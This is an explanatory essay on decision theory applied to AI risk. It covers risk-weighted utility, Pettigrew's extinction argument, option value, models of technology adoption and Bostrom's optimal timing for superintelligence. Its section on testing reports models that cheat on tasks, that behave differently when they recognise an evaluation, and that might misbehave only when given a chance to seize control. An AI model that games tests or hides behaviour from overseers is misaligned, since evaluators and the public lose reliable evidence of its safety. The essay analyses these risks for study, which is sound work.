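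A government that foresaw this could bind itself in advance, or settle for a plan it would stick to. Either course requires a sacrifice that an expected-utility maximiser never has to make. Some philosophers think this is enough to show that the theory is irrational. Others think that a person who cares about guarantees has good reason to reconsider once the guarantees have changed. Critics also object that people who use such theories will sometimes refuse free information. Buchak replies that information can mislead.

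The theory doesn't settle how cautious anyone should be, either. Squaring the chances is only an example, and a person may just as consistently choose weights that favour the best outcomes. Bottomley and Williamson (2023) reject both approaches in *Rational risk‐aversion*, arguing that expected utility theory forbids reasonable preferences and that theories like Buchak's have other faults.

### When extinction is not the worst outcome

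Caution about the worst case favours survival only if extinction is the worst case. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) considers what follows if something else would be worse. He examines longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and happy future for humanity. He grants that the best acts are those with the best outcomes, and accepts longtermists' account of how good each outcome would be, but denies that people must always choose the option with the highest expected value. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life. A future in which ten billion people live for a billion years would be worth 10^19 such years if they were happy, and −10^19 if they were as miserable as people can be.

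Pettigrew assumes the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, and raises each chance to the power 1.5, which represents fairly moderate caution. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species, and otherwise none, about as much as a guarantee of seeing 35.

| | Long happy future | Long miserable future |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
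| Contribution to expected value | +10^14 | −10^12 |
| Weight with a power of 1.5 | about 1 in 32 million | about 1 in 7 million |
| Contribution to risk-weighted value | about +3 × 10^11 | about −1.5 × 10^12 |

The happy future outweighs the miserable one a hundredfold in the ordinary expected value, but after the weighting the miserable future outweighs the happy one almost five to one. The other futures in the model, extinction within a century and a middling future, contribute too little to change the balance. A donor who follows Buchak's theory should therefore prefer a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity over one that prevents extinction. Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He expects many readers to conclude that one of the premises is wrong, and says he doesn't know what to conclude.

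His result holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it depends more on how he values the futures. If art, knowledge and other goods made the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, without making the miserable one worse, the donor would go back to preventing extinction. At a slightly higher power of 1.6, even an eightfold increase wouldn't be enough.

Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who aren't cautious themselves. He imagines the leader of eight roped hikers, three of whom would rather turn back than risk a dangerous climb. She can't consult them, and he thinks she should turn back. He infers that anyone who might harm a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the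 case better. They add that our choices affect which people will exist and how cautious those people will be, so there may be no fixed set of attitudes to respect. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds that no known way of combining people's attitudes works when the population depends on the choice.

In their most practical reply, they accept the case for caution but reject hastening extinction as the remedy. Someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of misery with the same chance of a good future than with the same chance of extinction. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire. People would be unlikely to consent to it, and the likely means, such as war or a rush to build dangerous AI, could leave people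 alive and miserable.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which Buchak's theory makes a useful new ability look harmful. There is a 30 per cent chance that all civilisations become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70 per cent chance that they all become utopias, worth +100 each. With squared chances, one planet's future is worth −2, so humanity would rather die out. It could do so now, or wait to see whether it can reach a second planet and prevent a civilisation there as well. There is an even chance that it can. Waiting could let humanity prevent another gamble that it considers unacceptable, yet it scores −15.5, compared with −2 for dying out at once, because the possibility of ending with two empty planets takes more weight away from the best outcome than from the worst.

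Pettigrew's basic point still holds despite these replies, and it can count against building AI as well as against survival. Suppose that the good future is worth 2 and that building carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. With squared chances, building is worth 1.28, so a cautious person should go ahead. If 5 percentage points then shift from the good future to a miserable one worth −2, the ordinary expected value falls only from 1.6 to 1.4, but the risk-weighted value falls to 0.93, and the same person should refuse.

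### Which criticisms need a different theory?

Someone who maximises expected utility can still make most of the objections to netting a chance of utopia against a chance of extinction. They can deny that twice the wealth, or twice the number of happy people, is twice as good. They can put an upper limit on utility, or assign extinction a far lower utility than today's path because it ends every later choice. They can also object that a balance of forecasts hides how widely the forecasts differ.

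A person has to reject expected utility theory if they want a guarantee to count for more than the utilities allow, as most people seem to in Allais's second choice. They also have to reject it if they would refuse any extra risk of extinction, however large the benefit, because that violates the continuity condition.

You can't tell from one decision about AI which kind of critic somebody is. Suppose two people are both undecided at a 20 per cent risk. One maximises expected utility and values the good future at 1.25, while the other squares the chances and values it at 1.56. They will disagree only over other gambles, unless they can measure the good future's value without relying on gambles. Bankman-Fried and Pettigrew both thought total happiness was such a measure. A critic who accepts it can still refuse double-or-nothing, either by denying that utility rises in proportion to happiness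 or by giving up expected utility, and only the second requires a new theory of rational choice.

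## What difference does it make that extinction cannot be undone?

A government that holds off on building advanced AI this year can still build it next year, when it knows more, but after extinction nobody is left to use what they have learned. The comparison so far has left this out, because it treated the choice between building and staying on today's path as one that could never be revisited.

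Someone who values extinction at 0 and today's path at 1 should already have counted everything that people would lose for ever, so a further penalty for permanence would count the same loss twice. But the expected value calculation leaves out the chance to choose again later. *Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, and economists first worked out how to measure it for wild land.

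### Wild land and widget factories

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that an owner could develop now or later. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

Suppose that developing the land now brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period, development will turn out to be worth either +100 or −60, compared with leaving the land wild. The two are equally likely, and the owner will know which it is before the second period starts. The average is +20, so an analyst who works with averages values developing now at 10 + 20 = 30 and waiting at only 20. But an owner who waits will develop only if the news is good, which makes waiting worth

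0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

The option value is the 30 that the analyst missed, and it is enough to reverse the recommendation.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *D* and *P* are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, the option value is

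E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

The first term applies to an owner who learns before choosing, and the second to one who must choose before learning. The difference can't be negative, because an owner who learns first can ignore what they learned. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply used the averages.

The formula does not assume a dislike of risk. The landowner only adds up money, and Bankman-Fried, who claimed to be risk-neutral about the welfare of the whole world, would have had the same reason to wait.

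In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment. In their model, as Fisher presents it, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. Suppose the factory costs $1,600 and a widget sells for $200, but next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building today brings in $2,200 on average, a profit of $600. If the firm waits, it will build only if the price rises, for a profit of $1,700 next year. Because the chance of that is one half, waiting is worth $773 today, after discounting by a year. The firm should therefore wait, even though building today would make money on average.

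Fisher considers the landowner's and the firm's option values equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes this and divides the firm's option value into the value of the news and the value of postponement itself. In the example, the news is worth about $227 and a year's delay costs about $55, so the advantage of waiting is $173. People who argue about delaying AI also need to estimate both the value of what would be learned and the loss from the delay itself.

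### A design that might be fatal

Suppose today's path is worth 1, success with advanced AI is worth 10 and extinction is worth 0, and the technology as designed has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Building it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the only alternative is never to build it, which is worth 1, building has a much higher expected value, and the risk would have to reach 90 per cent for the two options to be equal.

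We can now add the option of waiting for a test that reveals whether the design is fatal. Waiting reduces the prize by 5 per cent, so a safe design is worth 9.5 instead of 10.

| Choice | If the design is safe (80%) | If the design is fatal (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Build now | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, and abandon a fatal design | 9.5 | 1 | 7.8 |
| Wait, and repair a fatal design | 9.5 | 9 | 9.4 |

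Whether to wait depends on what people can do with the test result. The test is perfect in both of the last two rows, yet waiting is a mistake in one and the best choice in the other.

If they can only abandon a fatal design, a large prize counts against waiting. The delay loses 5 per cent of the prize in four cases out of five, or 4 per cent on average. In the fifth case the test saves today's path, which adds 0.2 on average, so waiting is better only if the prize is worth less than 5. If they can repair the design and keep nine tenths of the prize, the test saves 18 per cent of the prize on average and the delay still loses only 4 per cent, so waiting is better however large the prize is. Someone who expects utopia therefore has a very strong reason to wait if the test could let them fix the design, but little reason if it could only make them give up.

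The repair doesn't have to be good or certain for waiting to be worth as much as building now. A fatal design only has to be worth 2 on average once people know about it. A one-in-eight chance of a successful repair is enough for that, provided that everyone goes back to today's path if the repair fails.

Waiting is the best choice here because extinction cannot be undone. Suppose instead that a failed AI left people where they started, and they could then repair it for a prize of 9. Building at once would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, which beats waiting. For the same reason, software companies are often right to release early and fix bugs later.

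This argument is an ordinary expected-value calculation with one more option included. It doesn't require a precautionary principle, which would restrict a technology before anyone had proved it dangerous.

### Adopting AI as the evidence comes in

The test in this example arrives all at once, but *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which people learn about a new technology gradually. Each sector can switch from an old technology to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

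The planner starts with a probability *μ* that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate *λ*, and every year without it makes the planner more optimistic. The belief changes at the rate

−*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

Acemoglu and Lensman set *μ*, the initial probability that a disaster is coming, at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so *λ*, the yearly arrival rate, is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

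A sector should switch to the new technology when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that a disaster strikes that year and leaves the sector unable to switch back, multiplied by what it would then lose. If half the sectors that have switched can't go back, that chance starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent a year. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

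In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. By their formula, about 29 per cent of sectors should have switched after 30 years in the slower-growth case, but only about 14 per cent in the faster-growth case.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it. The planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from the chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology.

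The delays of 40 and 60 years are a poor guide to how long anyone should delay advanced AI. The two technologies start out equally good, and after ten years the new one is only 6 or 20 per cent better, so people give up almost nothing by waiting at first. They would give up much more by holding back an AI that could already cure diseases. The 20 per cent chance of harm is also a rough guess. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled a survey median of about 10 per cent for existential risk to allow for lesser harms.

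The model fits extinction badly in other ways. In the model, damage falls only on the sectors that use the technology, but an AI that killed everyone would also kill people in sectors that had not adopted it. Adopting the technology sector by sector therefore limits the spread of disinformation or job losses much better than it limits the risk of extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that subtracting damages from output, as they do, may not suit existential risk.

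Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the planner learns at the same speed however many sectors have switched. That is reasonable for misuses that people can spot early. But if the danger comes from a system that nobody has built yet, people learn little about it from years without a disaster. Finally, the model has no equivalent of the repair in the earlier example. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption could become optimal if regulation or something else could prevent misuse.

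### Waiting can be final too

Roughly 60 million people die every year, and delaying advanced AI would be as irreversible as extinction for anyone it would have saved. Nick Bostrom weighs such deaths against the risk of extinction in a 2026 working paper on when to build superintelligence. A war or a pandemic could also destroy civilisation in the meantime. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that people who delay often lose some benefits and sometimes miss their chance altogether.

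The 5 per cent in the example has to cover all of this. If people can only abandon a fatal design, waiting stops being worthwhile once it reduces the prize by more than 2.5 per cent. That limit rises to 22.5 per cent if they can repair the design for a prize of 9. People who want to delay AI and people who want to hurry may therefore agree about the risk of extinction but disagree about how easy it would be to fix a dangerous design.

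A pause might also become permanent, because governments lose interest or the institutions that enforce it resist ending it. If that leaves the world on today's path, worth 1, then a pause with a one-in-six chance of becoming permanent is no better than building now, even when the test is perfect and repairs work:

(5/6) × 9.4 + (1/6) × 1 = 8

And if a rival builds the same fatal design in the meantime, the news comes too late for everyone.

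These are serious objections to waiting as a general policy, but they are much weaker against a short delay with a definite purpose, such as finishing a test whose result could change the design.

### Finding out by building

Fisher and Hanemann note in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that the information in Arrow and Fisher's model arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Information about some dangers of AI may not arrive this way. If nobody can tell how a superintelligent system would behave without building something close to one, waiting would not help us find out. In the example, waiting would then reduce the prize by 5 per cent and leave the risk at 20 per cent, so it would be worth 7.6, less than building now.

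Learning by building can be worth a considerable risk. Suppose a prototype would show whether the full design is fatal, in time to fix it, but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone itself. Building the prototype first is worth 0.99 × 9.4, or about 9.3, compared with 8 for going straight to the full system. It is the better choice whenever the prototype's risk is below about 15 per cent. This is a good argument for building weaker systems before stronger ones, as long as the weaker ones behave enough like the stronger ones for what we learn to apply.

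*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company learns by scaling up its technology and by letting time pass, and it can't scale back down. Some side effects may show up only when the technology is both large enough and old enough. The regulator doesn't know how much the company has learned, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and revising the cap as news arrives.

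The cap works partly because it lets the company go slower. The company gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. If even such a company holds back, it may have private reasons to worry, and society benefits from its restraint. Of the policies that give the same guarantee, this is the only one that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

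However, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that harm increases smoothly with scale, so a small enough step can do only a little harm. This assumption fails if a system becomes able to take over at some unknown level of capability, because the small step that reaches that level looks like all the others.

AI companies already deploy models in steps and learn from each one. OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, rebuilt the safeguards and turned the failures into new tests. It found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This corresponds to the repair branch of the example, because people survived the failures and could correct them.

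Independent evaluators use the same kind of evidence. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators' confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a period without incident is evidence of safety. But this evidence exists only because the company had already released the model, and it covers only the opportunities for harm that the model had in those weeks. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a good record for one model would be weak evidence about the next.

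### Would a test show the danger?

The example assumed a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test catches only some fatal designs but never flags a safe one, and that people repair every design it flags and build the rest.

| Share of fatal designs the test catches | Value of waiting and repairing | Risk that a design which passed is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.4 | 0% |
| 50% | 8.5 | 11% |
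| 22% | 8.0 | 16% |
| 0% | 7.6 | 20% |

The wait is justified if the test catches more than about 22 per cent of fatal designs, so even a fairly poor test is good enough. But passing a poor test is not very reassuring. If a test catches half of all fatal designs, a design that passes it still carries an 11 per cent risk.

Nobody knows which row describes today's tests. The best outside evidence comes from reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed what the report says about *misalignment*, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They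 found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so better evidence may exist inside the company.

Limited capability is reassuring only while it lasts, and it is becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It had to rely on past trends and some information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had much greater access in November, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic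 risk from the July models was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

A further problem with behavioural tests is that the model may notice it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

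Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, though, a developer could see little cheating in tests and much more in use.

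Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the test's true purpose and fell when it was told a false one.

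A developer therefore can't correct test results by assuming they always look too good. Hsu and Arnesen's more worrying finding is that models did better once they had information about the test's purpose, because a model would need that ability to hide something.

More realistic tests may help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, proposes simulating how a new model would behave in anonymised conversations from a recent deployment. This makes the test harder for the model to recognise and covers more of what users do. It is likely to work best for failures in ordinary use, but it could miss a model that would misbehave only if it had a real chance to seize control, because old conversations might never include such a chance.

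Today's tests find faults, and developers repair some of them. There is good evidence that this works for misbehaviour that is common and visible, but poor evidence that it works for a hidden flaw that would matter only once, in a situation nobody can safely stage. Similarly, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about "likely to be mitigated", but considers harm from unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

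If tests can't find the fatal flaw, delay can still be worthwhile if it makes designs safer in general. In the example, a wait that loses 5 per cent of the prize and reveals nothing is worthwhile if safety research during it lowers the risk from 20 per cent to below about 16. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to this case by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time. They assume that a technology's harms are at least as hard to fix at a larger scale as at a smaller one. If AI's harms are harder to fix at a larger scale, a year of safety research does more good before companies build the largest systems than after.

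## Is it better to wait, and for whom?

By the break-even formula, someone who values the good future at 1,000 times today's path should accept a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction rather than never build advanced AI. They may still have reason to wait. If the risk is 20 per cent now and would be 10 per cent in a few years, they can have the same future later at half the risk.

### The prize on both sides

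Write *p* for the risk of building now, *q* for the risk after a wait, and *d* for the share of the prize that people lose by waiting. Building now is worth (1 − *p*) × *U*, and building later is worth (1 − *d*) × (1 − *q*) × *U*. Waiting is better if

*d* < 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)

This result does not depend on *U*, the value of the good future. Cutting the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth losing up to 11 per cent of *U* (1 − 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.11), whether the good future is three times or three million times as good as today's path.

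| Value of the good future | Break-even risk if the alternative is never building | Break-even risk if the alternative is building later, at a 10% risk and a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 67% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 14.5% |

An enthusiast can therefore cite the size of AI's potential benefits against a permanent ban, but not against a delay that only postpones those benefits.

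How long it takes to lose 11 per cent of the chance of seeing the good future depends on who is waiting. Someone with a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year loses that much in under five years. A species with a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year takes about 118 years.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a short wait. It takes a person-affecting view and considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and without a medical revolution the rest will die within decades.

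He therefore compares building superintelligence to surgery for advanced heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might die on the operating table, but without the operation, a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once raises life expectancy if the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies

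(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. This is the break-even formula with *S* at 40 and *U* at 1,400. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the figure would be 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, it would be 33 per cent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents or let people live as computer uploads. When readers on the forum LessWrong questioned the number, Bostrom said he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily. He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is quite high, because he had seen opponents of AI claim otherwise.

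### When to operate

A patient can also put off an operation until surgeons have learned to do it more safely. Bostrom's next model allows for this. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), *n* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p* the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. For someone alive now, a launch after *t* years gives an expected

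(1 − e^(−*mt*))/*m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*))/*n*

years of life. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *r*)

or at once if the risk is already lower.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is 5% today | 20% today | 50% today | 95% today |
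|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the paper prints 14.3 years. A reader noticed that it should be 31.4, and Bostrom's formula confirms it.)

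Most of these waits are short because the benefit of one more year is small. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. A year's delay lowers it to 18 per cent, so the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 per cent, an improvement of one fortieth. But one person in forty dies during that year, so the gain and the loss cancel out. If the risk is 50 per cent, the same rate of progress raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, an improvement of one tenth, which easily outweighs the loss from waiting a year.

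An early launch is favoured when safety work achieves almost nothing, because people die while they wait for it, and also when safety work succeeds quickly, because it is soon finished. The longest waits occur when the risk is very high and safety work lowers it slowly.

Bostrom's model overstates how many people die during a short wait. He gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent yearly chance of death because that produces an average of 40 remaining years. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

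That makes a large difference to the result. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, perhaps to 0.9 per cent in ten years. If *m* is 0.9 per cent, a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of almost ten years, not eight months. This difference supports Bostrom's warning not to fixate on his specific numbers.

### Impatience and the value of a longer life

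Bostrom adds three refinements to the model, one at a time. He first discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, then makes life after the launch twice as good as life today, and finally lets each extra year of life count for less than the one before. The table applies his formulas to a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, except in the second column, where the alternative is never to launch.

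| Assumptions | Break-even risk against never launching | Wait if the risk is 20% today | Wait if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years of life also lose value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

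Discounting alone lowers the break-even risk of extinction from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and a life expectancy of 40 years has a present value of 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much.

Discounting usually favours a later launch, because it reduces the value of the centuries people could gain more than the value of the decades they put at risk. But if life after the launch would be much better than life today, an impatient person wants it to start soon, so a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch.

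Bostrom represents the falling value of extra years with a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from studies of how people value health. (Jones's values of 1 to 3 measure the curvature for consumption, a different quantity.) Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. With a curvature of 0.26, however, a person should still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their discounted remaining years. That is surely more than most people would accept, so the last row of the table probably still overstates people's willingness to risk death.

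The prize cancels out in this model too. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, launching at once would be best only if today's risk were below about 34 per cent, assuming a discount rate of 3 per cent and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. Above that threshold, waiting is better because the chance of success grows faster than people lose the prize through death and discounting.

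A planner who waits for the best moment to launch doesn't necessarily end up with a low risk. With all three refinements, if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the risk at launch is between 18 and 22 per cent for any starting risk of 20 per cent or more. The risk at launch is about 4 per cent if safety work halves the risk every year.

### A pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Until someone builds a superintelligent system, or one that could soon become superintelligent, researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once it exists, they can study it, run it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall" and expects the easiest discoveries to come first.

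In his example, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. If the system is ready today, the best pause ends when progress slows down, which is after 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

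The rule for *d* shows why someone who starts at a 20 per cent risk stops waiting after 1.3 years. By then, the risk has fallen to about 10.5 per cent, a reduction worth almost 11 per cent of the prize. At the model's death and discount rates, waiting that long lowers the prize's value by about 7 per cent. Another year would lower the value by over 5 per cent and the risk by only half a percentage point.

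Bostrom also asks whether a planner should speed up the system's development. He summarises his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing before launch. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, while safety work reduces a 20 per cent risk by 5 per cent a year. On that schedule, the planner would pause for 3.6 months once the system was built and launch at a risk of about 8.3 per cent. If the planner could have the system today, it would be better to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at 10.5 per cent. The launch would come nine years earlier, with about two percentage points more risk.

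This advice depends on the model's assumption that the windfall is just as large when developers hurry. But a rushed project might produce a system that is harder to study, or leave too few trained researchers to study it.

Testing the system during the pause helps the planner learn how risky it is. In another version of the model, the risk has seven possible values, from 1 to 99 per cent, which the planner initially considers equally likely. A dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. If the system is ready today and progress in the middle years is slow, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If progress in those years is faster, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. The planner is better off in both cases, because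 safe systems launch sooner and dangerous ones later.

Someone would have to enforce the pause. Bostrom most favours a leading developer using its own lead to work on safety, since this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that today's leads are a few months, which might cover the first 3.6 months of the windfall but not the following year.

A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer. Bostrom fears that a moratorium with exemptions for national security would move AI into the military, and that a global ban could become permanent or need an oppressive authority to enforce it. Computers and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, and AI could then advance dangerously fast when the pause ended. One reader replied on LessWrong that several of these outcomes describe a failed pause, and that a successful one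 would cover computers and algorithms too. That is a fair point about what to aim for, but anyone who campaigns for a pause also has to consider that it might fail.

### People who can't wait

The best time to launch superintelligence differs among people alive today, and an average over all of them hides this conflict. Suppose the risk from launching falls by 10 per cent a year. By Bostrom's basic formula, someone with a life expectancy of ten years should want to launch as soon as the risk is below 48 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the yearly risk of death that superintelligence is assumed to give everyone, so in terms of life expectancy she has no reason to hurry until ageing begins to raise her risk of death.

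People whose lives are hard also have less to lose and more to gain. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. So a government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, should generally launch sooner.

Bostrom considers the opposing view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, the best launch date would be much later, because the old have almost nothing to gain from longevity while the young could lose the normal lifespan they expect. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

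Bostrom expects concern for family to have little net effect on this conflict, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

All of this assumes the treatments reach everybody. A reader on LessWrong asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the extra centuries. Average life expectancy would barely change, and almost no risk would be worth taking. But if one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and everyone else still got 40, the average would rise to 53.6 years. Under the simplest model, a 25 per cent risk of death would then be acceptable, even though the other 99 people would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

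Bostrom notes that the powerful may have the opposite bias. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each new generation of them may prefer to wait a few more decades, so the launch might never happen.

### Is 97 per cent an acceptable risk?

Bostrom notes in footnotes that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion pointed out that the simplest model, like Jones's, therefore treats a chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing that share of people for certain. On that model, a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone is no worse than killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but it is better than the first for anyone who cares even slightly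 about future generations, because the survivors could have children.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy for risks up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same.

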